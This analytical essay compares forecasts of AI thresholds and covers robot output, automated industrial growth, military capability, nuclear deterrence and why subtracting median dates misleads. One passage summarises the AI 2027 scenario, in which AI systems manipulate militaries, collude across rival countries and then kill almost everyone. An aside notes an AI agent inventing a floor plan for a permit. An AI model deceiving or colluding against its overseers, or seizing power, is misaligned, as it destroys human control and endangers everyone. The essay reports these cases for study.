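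The table gives their estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after the surge in demand.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

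Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a robot with human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. The wait would be somewhat shorter on Epoch's figures. If humanoid output reached 5–10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2033 or 2034, six or seven years after the surge began, and a billion after nine or ten years. These totals include robots that will have worn out, which could be most of them if Lee is right about durability.

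The surge is an assumption, and market forecasts that don't include one are far lower. IDC expects humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030, roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the study's plausible range. If robots became highly capable in 2030, the industry would be about that size, and because factories take time to build, it would take several more years to produce tens of millions of robots.

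### People working under AI direction

AI might not need robots for physical work, because it could tell people what to do. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while AI supplies the expertise. Lee thinks that if people were willing to work that way, this would be possible a decade or more before robots could, at a reasonable cost, do everything people can do.

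AI direction could ease the shortage of skilled labour that limited output in the previous section. An office worker who would need years to qualify as an electrician might be useful much sooner with an expert watching every move. However, instructions through an earpiece can't give someone a steady hand, and a worker who doesn't know what a loose bearing feels like may not report it. AI direction would therefore help most with jobs that are hard because they require a lot of knowledge.

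If AI planned a country's whole industry but every factory still depended on people's hands, removing the people would stop production. AI production would then fall short of adequacy, the lowest industrial threshold on Cotra's scale, even if output were several times today's. A forecaster interested in output should therefore track something besides these grades.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an arrangement would need. Cotra imagines millions of robots with perhaps thousands of people to help them. Lee expects far more people to be needed, because the tasks left to humans are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and someone else has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Mapping the whole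 stack and tracking that number as it falls, as Cotra wants researchers to do, would be more informative than counting humanoid robot shipments.

### An expansion that feeds itself

Once robots can make robots, factories and power plants, industry can grow without more human workers. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industry as a whole could then grow.

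A simplified version with a single product shows the method. Suppose each unit of yearly output uses up a units of materials and needs k units of equipment, and a fraction d of the equipment wears out every year. If producers reinvest everything that is left, the growth rate is

g = (1 − a) / k − d

and output doubles every (ln 2)/g years. With illustrative values of 0.5 for a, 0.75 for k and 0.1 for d, g is 0.57 a year and the doubling time is about 15 months. Binder does this for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, which means doubling in under 11 months. At today's level of use, the rate is 0.56, which means doubling in about 15.

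The US economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without people to staff them.

Construction delays don't lower the estimated growth rate much. With six months for buildings and just over one month for equipment, it falls from 0.79 to 0.63. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a separate delay for each industry and gets 0.68, so output still doubles in about a year. Poorer ores make little difference, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after a few doublings, and Binder thinks replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time towards two years.

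Today's economy could not start growing at that speed, because it makes too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition, using energy output to measure the size of the economy. If half of output were invested and construction took six months, energy output would double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. The starting investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler calculation, the economy takes about five years to double if 13% of GDP initially goes into automated industry, and about twelve years if only 0.1% does. The delay is only seven years because the automated sector doubles every year, which is fast enough to make up the 130-fold difference in that time.

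All of these periods begin when AI and robots can already do all the work. They don't include the time between the remote-work threshold and that point, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

Technology would also improve during the expansion, which Binder deliberately ignores. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that robots could earn back their cost quickly enough for their number to double within months. It also cites living things such as duckweed, which can double its mass in under two days, as evidence of what is physically possible. But duckweed's growth falls far short of showing that anyone could build a chip factory that fast, and it is weak evidence about the first few doublings.

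Chips are the most disputed bottleneck. A reader of Binder's series thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be too difficult, however much money companies spent. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This is a real weakness, since the cost of EUV machines doesn't show how long a supplier would take to make twice as many. Another reader suggested expanding production of older, simpler chips instead, which would help if robots could run on them.

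The number of chips needed depends on how much computation physical work requires. Binder assumes that one eight-chip server could replace more than a hundred workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computation per hour as cognitive ones. In its example, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. This 80-year gap comes largely from assuming that computing power grows by only about 20% a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the starting rate in METR's simpler model, the gap would be about 17 years, and more efficient software would shorten it.

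Some tasks may also resist automation for a long time. Jones argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost their other tasks could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes they could learn the work and would move to where it was. If they did, industry could expand enormously even if Lee is right that robots will leave the last 1% to people, but it would not be self-sufficient.

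## What military capability requires beyond remote work

Greenblatt's broadest milestone, AI stack + conflict parity, covers winning wars as well as the industrial work described in the previous section. AI reaches it when firing every human who maintains and improves the AI stack or works to win wars would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives it a median date of late 2034.

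Greenblatt includes among the requirements for military capability mining, construction and manufacturing, research in fields from energy to biotechnology, cyber attack and defence, and what he calls squishy skills, such as strategy, tactics and logistics. Factories must also be able to run without people, because otherwise the army could fight only until its ammunition ran out. Greenblatt allows a brief period for adapting robots and factories, during which the AI itself must not improve.

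Parity compares AI with the people on its own side, so it doesn't show which side would win. Two countries could both reach it and fight to a stalemate. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects every country to rely wholly on an automated military by the time AI reaches supremacy in AI production, the later grade at which people only get in the way. Even then, some of those militaries would lose to others.

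### Planning, fighting and supplying a war

The table sorts military work by what it needs.

| Activity | Work done through a computer | Machines in the field | Mass production over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Design and simulation | Trials of prototypes | Little until production starts |
| Cyber operations | Nearly all of it | Little | Chips and data centres |
| Strategy | Analysis and planning | Sensors that supply information | Stockpiles that make a plan possible |
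| Tactics | Coordinating units | Vehicles and robots that can act when communications fail | Replacements for losses |
| Logistics | Planning routes and stocks | Loading, driving and repair under attack | Fuel, spare parts and ammunition |
| Manufacturing | Design and scheduling | Robots on the factory floor | Factories, machine tools and power plants |

An AI past the remote-work threshold could do most of the work in the first column, and armies have a lot of that work. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI that combines intelligence reports, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, shortening some decisions from days to minutes. The paper proposes replacing today's large headquarters staffs with smaller ones supported by AI.

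Cyber operations are the closest to pure remote work, but they have rarely had broad or lasting effects on a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this is because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyber operations much more important, mainly by ending the shortage of experts. AI would probably help less with prediction, because an attacker can't fully study a network that the defender keeps hidden and can change.

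Faster planning also can't supply soldiers with new equipment. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AI produced a brilliant idea for a new weapon, someone would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to learn to use it. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions over which organisations have conflicting interests, and better analysis can inform those decisions without removing the conflicts.

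### An opponent who adapts

Military ability is harder to forecast than ability at most remote work, such as preparing tax returns, because an enemy changes its behavior to defeat the system. A system that succeeds against today's opponent may fail once that opponent has studied it.

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines the contest between hiding and finding, among others. According to the account of the report in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, AI can combine satellite images, radar and radio signals faster than any analyst. But it can also manage decoys and false signals for the side that is hiding, so the battlefield may become more confusing.

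The RAND team's mathematical reason is that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an AI might do well on typical ones or manage with an approximate answer. But an intelligent opponent will try to create the worst cases, and a computer can't analyse information that its sensors didn't collect.

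*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. An online shop, for instance, handles millions of similar orders and quickly finds out when it gets one wrong, while a general staff may fight one major war in a generation, against an enemy it has never fought before.

Some military decisions are also too rare and too dangerous to test. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the autonomous-weapons expert Paul Scharre, recounts how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five. To be 95% confident that an automated system would make a fatal mistake in fewer than one such crisis in 1,000, a government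 would need to see it handle about 3,000 realistic crises without a fatal mistake. Simulations could supply that many, but they would cover only the kinds of crisis their designers had thought of.

### When numbers outweigh skill

Even a much better force can lose to a larger one. A standard model of attrition, the Lanchester square law, gives a force's strength as

q × N²

where N is the number of units and q is how lethal each one is. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

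In an example ScienceBlog takes from the RAND report, 300 autonomous fighter jets meet 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Each side's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the jets 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left. The nine-to-one ratio is roughly the advantage that Germany's first jet fighter had over an American propeller plane in 1945. The RAND team thinks this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated peer.

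AI can make military aircraft cheaper, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no life support or pilot training. The report estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. Under Lanchester's square law, offsetting a nine-to-one advantage in quality takes three times as many aircraft, which at that price would cost about 64% as much as the better force. However, the cost and quality ratios come from different aircraft, and the square law assumes that all units can fire at one another from the start. Mountains, oceans and long supply lines often prevent that.

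### Two imaginary countries

Suppose one country has superhuman AI planners but ordinary factories, and its rival has automated drone factories but mediocre planners. We can use this scenario to test Greenblatt's milestone.

The country with superhuman planners does not reach the milestone, since its weapons production would stop without people. It might still win a short war. If better planning made each of its units three times as effective, its rival would need √3, or about 1.7, times as many units to match it. Starting from equal numbers, a rival whose force doubled every year would have that many in nine and a half months. The country with better planners would therefore have to win before then or stop the rival's drone factories. If an ocean separated the two countries, reaching the enemy might take much of that time.

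Superhuman planning might also help less than this. The RAND team expects local commanders, human or AI, to keep making many decisions, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. A more intelligent headquarters would use its information better but would still have to wait for reports, which the enemy would try to block.

Greenblatt's short definition is not detailed enough to determine whether the drone-making country reaches the milestone. Automated drone factories are not enough if people still make the chips and mine the ore. If the country has automated that work too, the result depends on how parity is applied. If it applies to the work as a whole, the country reaches the milestone, because going back to the AI of 2020 would shut down its factories, while firing all its people would only deprive it of some good generals. If parity must hold for each activity separately,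 the country reaches the milestone only if its mediocre AI planners are worth more than its human planners.

On the first reading, a country that has reached the milestone could lose a short war to one that hasn't. The milestone is therefore a better guide to how long an AI-run force could fight without people than to whether it would win.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner argues that reaching the remote-work threshold would soon lead to overwhelming military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts from AI that has automated AI research and quickly become superintelligent. That step depends on the feedback discussed in earlier sections, so the same doubts apply.

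Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work on weapons, and Aschenbrenner expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates what a technological lead could do with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

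These figures suggest that a country would need a lead of years, rather than months, for a decisive military advantage. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a country two years ahead would have weapons about 20 years more advanced, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. A country six months ahead would have weapons five years more advanced. For a six-month lead to equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, development would have to move at 40 to 60 times the normal pace, and prototype trials would have to speed up as much.

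The coalition also had its weapons in service, with trained crews. A country two years ahead in design would still have to build what it had designed. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, and the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30% a year, a two-year lead gives a country 1.7 times its rival's output. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's model of automated industry, a two-year lead would give it four times its rival's output, and a six-month lead 1.4 times. A fourfold advantage in numbers gives 16 times the fighting strength under the square law, so a long lead could be overwhelming even if both sides had similar weapons.

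Aschenbrenner and the RAND team differ on how much better one side's weapons can be. In the Gulf War, Iraq lost about 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. If one side's tanks were 100 times as lethal, the other would need ten times as many to compensate. If they were nine times as lethal, it would need three times as many. The RAND team's limit applies to opponents of similar standing, which Iraq was not. Whether it would apply to a rival that fell two years behind in AI therefore depends largely on the rival's standing by the time the leader had built its new weapons.

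Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could disable an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone had built a robot army. His argument therefore depends on cyber operations. The RAND team expects AI to help cyber defenders too, by writing software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network would become targets. Fearon accepts that if one side alone could find every weakness and disable the other's command systems, its conventional forces would become much stronger, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

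### What happens in the AI 2027 scenario

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues has many of the same steps, but neither the United States nor China uses a lead in AI to defeat the other. In August 2027, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but China is only two months behind at that point. In the version where the race continues, both countries' AI systems persuade the armed forces in 2028 that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and the generals drop their objections to taking people out of the decision loop.

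People build the first new factories while the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, so the build-up starts before AI has reached Greenblatt's milestone. By the end of 2028, after about one year, the factories make a million robots of various kinds a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible or ambitious after three years. The scenario's superintelligent managers might speed up construction, but this pace is one of its more demanding assumptions.

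In this story, both countries are heavily armed in 2029 and make peace. The deal is really between their AI systems, which agree on a joint successor that serves neither country, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone. AI gains the decisive advantage over humanity partly because two governments, each afraid of the other, gave it factories and weapons.

### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects better sensors to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and better missile defences to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. Fearon thinks that, even with superintelligence, neither is likely to become reliable enough to overcome deterrence.

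A disarming strike has to destroy almost every weapon at once. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to 82%. In practice, a single wrong assumption in the plan could let many weapons survive, and the attacker could not find the mistake beforehand because nothing short of the attack would fully test the plan.

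The defender can also respond by adding decoys, hiding more weapons and isolating its command systems from outside networks. Fearon considers several imagined AI abilities that might defeat these measures. He finds that arguing the measures would fail requires assuming ever more powerful AI, until the argument depends on something like mind control. He thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike, because attackers have many ways to overwhelm or avoid it.

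If Fearon is right, economic and technological superiority would matter much less against a nuclear power than it did in the Gulf War. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about the stakes.

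His argument is weaker if defenders have little time. A country might need years to build new submarines or move its weapons, and an AI lead might appear sooner. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The national-security site Lawfare considers it more important to ask whether AGI would break deterrence than who will develop it first.

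But the attacker would need time too, because it would have to manufacture sensors and interceptors, and a rival might notice the build-up and respond. Only a cyber attack could avoid most of this delay. Fearon expects the damage from such an attack to command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government. Deterrence therefore looks safer than Aschenbrenner claims during the first months of a lead, but less certain after only one side has had superintelligence and automated factories for several years.

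Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield may be able to seize territory from them, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can target them. A forecast that AI will be able to "win wars" by some date should therefore specify the opponent.

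### Acting on a threshold that nobody has reached

Governments might act on a military threshold before AI reaches it. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A country that wrongly feared it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. Miles Brundage shares this concern in his chapter and predicts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027. So someone can expect AI to reach the remote-work threshold very soon and still think that a race to exploit it would end badly for everyone.

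Rivals may also be unable to tell who has crossed a threshold. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this among the first limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect the shock from a nuclear test, but a new model in a data centre looks much like the old one from outside. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for this uncertainty by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled forces. They think this would be safer than racing all-out in the belief that the winner's advantage will last.

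### Capability and permission

An AI might be able to run a military operation long before any government lets it. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to limit military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The first limit would require a person to be involved each time a drone selects a target, while the second would let an AI choose all the targets once a person had approved the operation.

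China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

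A law requiring a person to approve every attack would complicate Greenblatt's test. Firing all the people would stop the fighting even if the AI could do everything else. To judge capability, a forecaster has to ask what would happen if the government dropped the law. Few people outside the armed forces could answer, because the law would also prevent the experience that would show what the AI can do alone.

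Human approval need not take many people. If 10,000 drones each needed ten decisions a day and an officer spent one minute on each decision, about 200 officers working eight-hour shifts could approve them all. The larger problems are delay and the need for a connection that an enemy can jam. One minute is also too short for much independent judgement. Petrov was useful in 1983 because he questioned the machine's warning, but an officer who sees only the AI's summary of each target has little basis for questioning it.

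In war, these disadvantages would pressure governments to drop the requirement, especially if they thought the other side already had. Governments could then permit military uses of AI much faster than regulators approve new civilian uses, which may take years.

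## How far apart the forecast dates are

Forecasters' dates for the same threshold are further apart than the dates most of them give for one threshold and the next. Cotra's median dates for parity in AI research and in AI production are about two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's dates for two broadly similar thresholds are less than four years apart. But recent median dates for AI that could do virtually all remote work range from around the start of 2028 to 2045.

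### The dates side by side

Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians in the table come from Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder come from the AI Futures Project's April update, and the group's later forecasts are from November.

In late November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "minimal AGI" he means AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the median forecasts as of February from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The table also includes Ege Erdil, who makes the case for timelines of decades, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

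| Forecaster | Threshold | Median, or chance by a date | Forecast made | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 | unclear at the time |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | April 2026 | unclear at the time |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
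| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 | none reported |
| Cotra | AI research parity | early 2030 | early 2026 | none stated |
| Cotra | AI production parity | mid-2032 | early 2026 | none stated |
| Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | early 2031 | early 2026 | ordinary regulation only |
| Greenblatt | TED-AI | second half of 2034 | early 2026 | ordinary regulation only |
| Greenblatt | AI stack + conflict parity | late 2034 | early 2026 | ordinary regulation only |
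| METR | 99% of AI R&D automated | late 2032 | February 2026 | current trends in computing and algorithms |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | February 2028 | February 2026 | none |
| Metaculus | General AI | July 2033 | February 2026 | none |
| Erdil | AI able to replace remote workers | about 2045 | spring 2025 | none stated |
| AI researchers | Every task | 2047 | 2023 | no major disruption to science |
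| AI researchers | Every occupation | 2116 | 2023 | no major disruption to science |

The two April forecasts for the Automated Coder are already out of date, because both forecasters now expect a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), in 2027.

Neither Metaculus question matches the remote-work threshold. An AI counts as weakly general if it passes a short list of tests, including a school maths exam and an old video game. The stricter question also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so the 2033 date partly depends on expected progress in robotics.

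Medians also don't show how spread out a forecast is. Greenblatt gives AI R&D parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by early 2031. The probability rises by roughly ten percentage points a year both before and after the end of 2028, so no single year stands out. He gives full automation, where firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%, a 26% chance by the end of 2028. He warns that these numbers are not very stable, and that his forecast had just moved noticeably later after another week of thought.

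### How much the dates have moved

Greenblatt's AI R&D parity and the AI Futures Project's SAR are similar enough to compare. SAR is somewhat harder to reach, because it compares AI with a team of the world's best researchers instead of the company's own staff. Yet Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach it in 2027, about four years before Greenblatt's median for parity.

Much of that difference may come from when they made the forecasts. Greenblatt settled his numbers in February and March, long before METR examined Anthropic's internal data. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, still gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Less than three months later, they had all moved their dates much earlier.

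Some forecasts shifted less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but, if there is no slowdown, would be surprised if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier mistake, since METR's findings largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

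Forecasts of the gaps between milestones have sometimes changed less than forecasts of the dates. In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also became about a year and a half earlier, so the gaps hardly changed. We should expect this when new evidence mostly shows that AI is further along than forecasters thought. But evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should also shorten the gaps.

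### Why subtracting medians overstates the gap

Suppose AI takes either 2 years (60% probability) or 20 years (40%) to reach a first threshold. Reaching a second threshold then takes either 1 more year (60%) or 15 more years (40%), regardless of how long the first took, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Years to first threshold | Further gap | Years to second threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
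| 2 | 1 | 3 | 36% |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 24% |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 16% |

The median time to reach the first threshold is 2 years. The median for the second is 17 years, since the chance of reaching it is only 36% within 3 years and doesn't pass 50% until year 17. The two medians are therefore 15 years apart, but the median gap between reaching the thresholds is 1 year. This is because each step is more likely to be fast than slow, but the chance that both are fast is below 50%.

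Averages don't have this problem. The average time is 9.2 years to the first threshold and 15.8 years to the second, and the difference of 6.6 years equals the average gap. But an average is useless if a forecaster thinks AI may never reach the threshold. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee gives a 10% or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives, so his average wait is infinite, even though his median is 50 years.

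This is why Greenblatt expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years from AI R&D parity to TED-AI if parity comes before 2035, although his median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart. If AI reached parity in 2029, adding 3.5 years would give a much later date for TED-AI than Greenblatt would expect.

That doesn't mean we should halve every difference in the table. If the gap were always three years, the medians would be exactly three years apart. The overstatement also shrinks when a slow first step tends to come with a slow second one. In the example, suppose the gap is 1 year whenever the first threshold takes 2 years, and 15 whenever it takes 20. The second threshold then has a 60% chance of taking 3 years, so the medians are 2 and 3, and subtracting them gives the right answer of 1 year. Greenblatt thinks that early arrival and short gaps go together. His 1.75 years is probably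 so short partly because it leaves out the futures in which AI research stalls until after 2035.

Subtracting one median from another can also make a gap look too small. Greenblatt's medians for TED-AI and for AI stack + conflict parity are both in the second half of 2034, but he told a reader that either could come first. TED-AI requires more capable AI, while the other milestone requires a lot of robots. If AI improves quickly, TED-AI probably comes first. If it improves slowly, industry has time to build robots that are good enough to run factories and fight before any AI can match the top experts. He expects the later milestone to follow fairly soon in both cases, but his medians are nearly identical because he averages over both orders.

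Forecasters can avoid these problems by estimating the gap itself. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander does this for the step from his knowledge-work threshold to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human experts in most fields. He gives a 25% chance that the step takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four, and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to take about two years to go from adequacy to parity, and less than one more year to go from parity to supremacy. We can check forecasts like these once AI reaches both milestones, even if every calendar date turns out wrong.

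### The case for decades

In spring 2025, Erdil's median date for AI that could replace remote workers was about 2045. One of the main reasons he gave in an essay for Epoch AI is that the date depends largely on which trend a forecaster extends. Benchmark scores have risen so fast that extending them gives dates within a few years, while economic measures, which rise only when AI does useful work, give much later dates. Forecasters have to choose a substitute like these because nobody has a long record of how much of all remote work AI can do.

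Measurements from 2026 show how much depends on this choice. Wiblin (2026) calculates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue, then $47 billion a year, would equal world GDP in early 2028 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five and a half months. The table adds two slower growth rates, using a world GDP of about $120 trillion.

| Trend | Extended until | Date |
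|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, through Fable 5.2's score | AI passes 99% of projects | May 2028 |
| METR's time horizon, doubling every 4 months | one work-year | September 2028 |
| METR's time horizon, doubling every 7 months | one work-year | June 2030 |
| Anthropic's revenue, growing 85-fold a year | world GDP | early 2028 |
| Anthropic's revenue, growing 5-fold a year | world GDP | 2031 |
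| Anthropic's revenue, doubling every year | world GDP | 2037 |
| Automation at its historical pace (Jones and Tonetti) | explosive growth | not by 2075 |

The revenue rows all start from the same company in the same month, but they end almost ten years apart. They aren't serious forecasts, because no company could earn the whole of world GDP.

This argument supports a wide spread of dates better than it supports a late median. Economic output lags behind AI capabilities, so measurements of what AI can do are probably the better guide to the remote-work threshold. Economic trends deserve more weight for the industrial thresholds, which AI can't reach until someone has built the robots and factories.

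Erdil also thought remote work would require several abilities AI still lacked, such as pursuing a goal coherently over long periods. Over the previous decade, developers had gained major new abilities by increasing training computation many orders of magnitude, and they can't keep that up. A thousandfold increase takes about seven years if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the starting rate in METR's model, but 38 years if it grows 20% a year. Wiblin puts growth in the number of machines that print advanced chips at about 20% a year. AI companies have increased their computing power faster than that, partly by taking a larger share of the chips that would have gone into phones and computers, but Wiblin expects them to be using a huge fraction of the total by 2030. Better chips and algorithms would shorten the wait. Still, someone who thinks AI will lack an essential ability in 2030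 has good reason to expect that ability much later.

AI that automated AI research could in principle find that ability without the extra chips. Erdil doubts this, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Wiblin thinks the question is open. He says that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, research might only double in speed, or it might become 10 or 20 times faster.

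Finally, Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often harder to automate than things they find difficult, such as mathematics. AI's success at mathematics and programming could therefore make it look closer to doing an ordinary job than it is. Wiblin gives examples from mid-2026. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, the best model met all of a project's requirements only about 3% of the time. An AI agent managing a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and spent most of its $18,000 in two months.

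Companies train AI intensively on work that a program can check, and Wiblin says nobody outside them knows how much this improves performance at work like running a café. More of the same training might be enough if it helps a lot, but if it helps little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager for years. Wiblin calls this one of the main disagreements between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who expect to wait another 15 to 25 years. In 2026 he moved his own forecasts about a year earlier. He considers fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

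Events since Erdil's essay have weakened the argument from missing abilities. In late 2025, sceptics said AI needed continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, before it could do significant work. Agents became useful within months, and Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning that would explain it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a much closer proxy for remote work than anything Erdil had in spring 2025, has also risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. A median of 2045 now requires progress on such work to slow sharply, and soon. Erdil's point about chips is a reason it might.

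Lee could accept that AI will do all remote work by 2028 and still keep his 50-year median for self-sufficient AI, because his doubts are about robots, maintenance and factory know-how. He and Cotra disagree by decades about how long the physical side will take, and AI doing all remote work early would settle only part of that disagreement.

### The 2023 survey and the effect of wording

The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 are now mainly of historical interest. AI researchers answered it in 2023, when the best model had a time horizon of a few minutes, and they were revising their views quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, rather than 2047.

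The survey still shows how much wording matters. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain why every occupation should take 69 years longer than every task. The gap was much smaller for early dates. Researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, and a 10% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2037.

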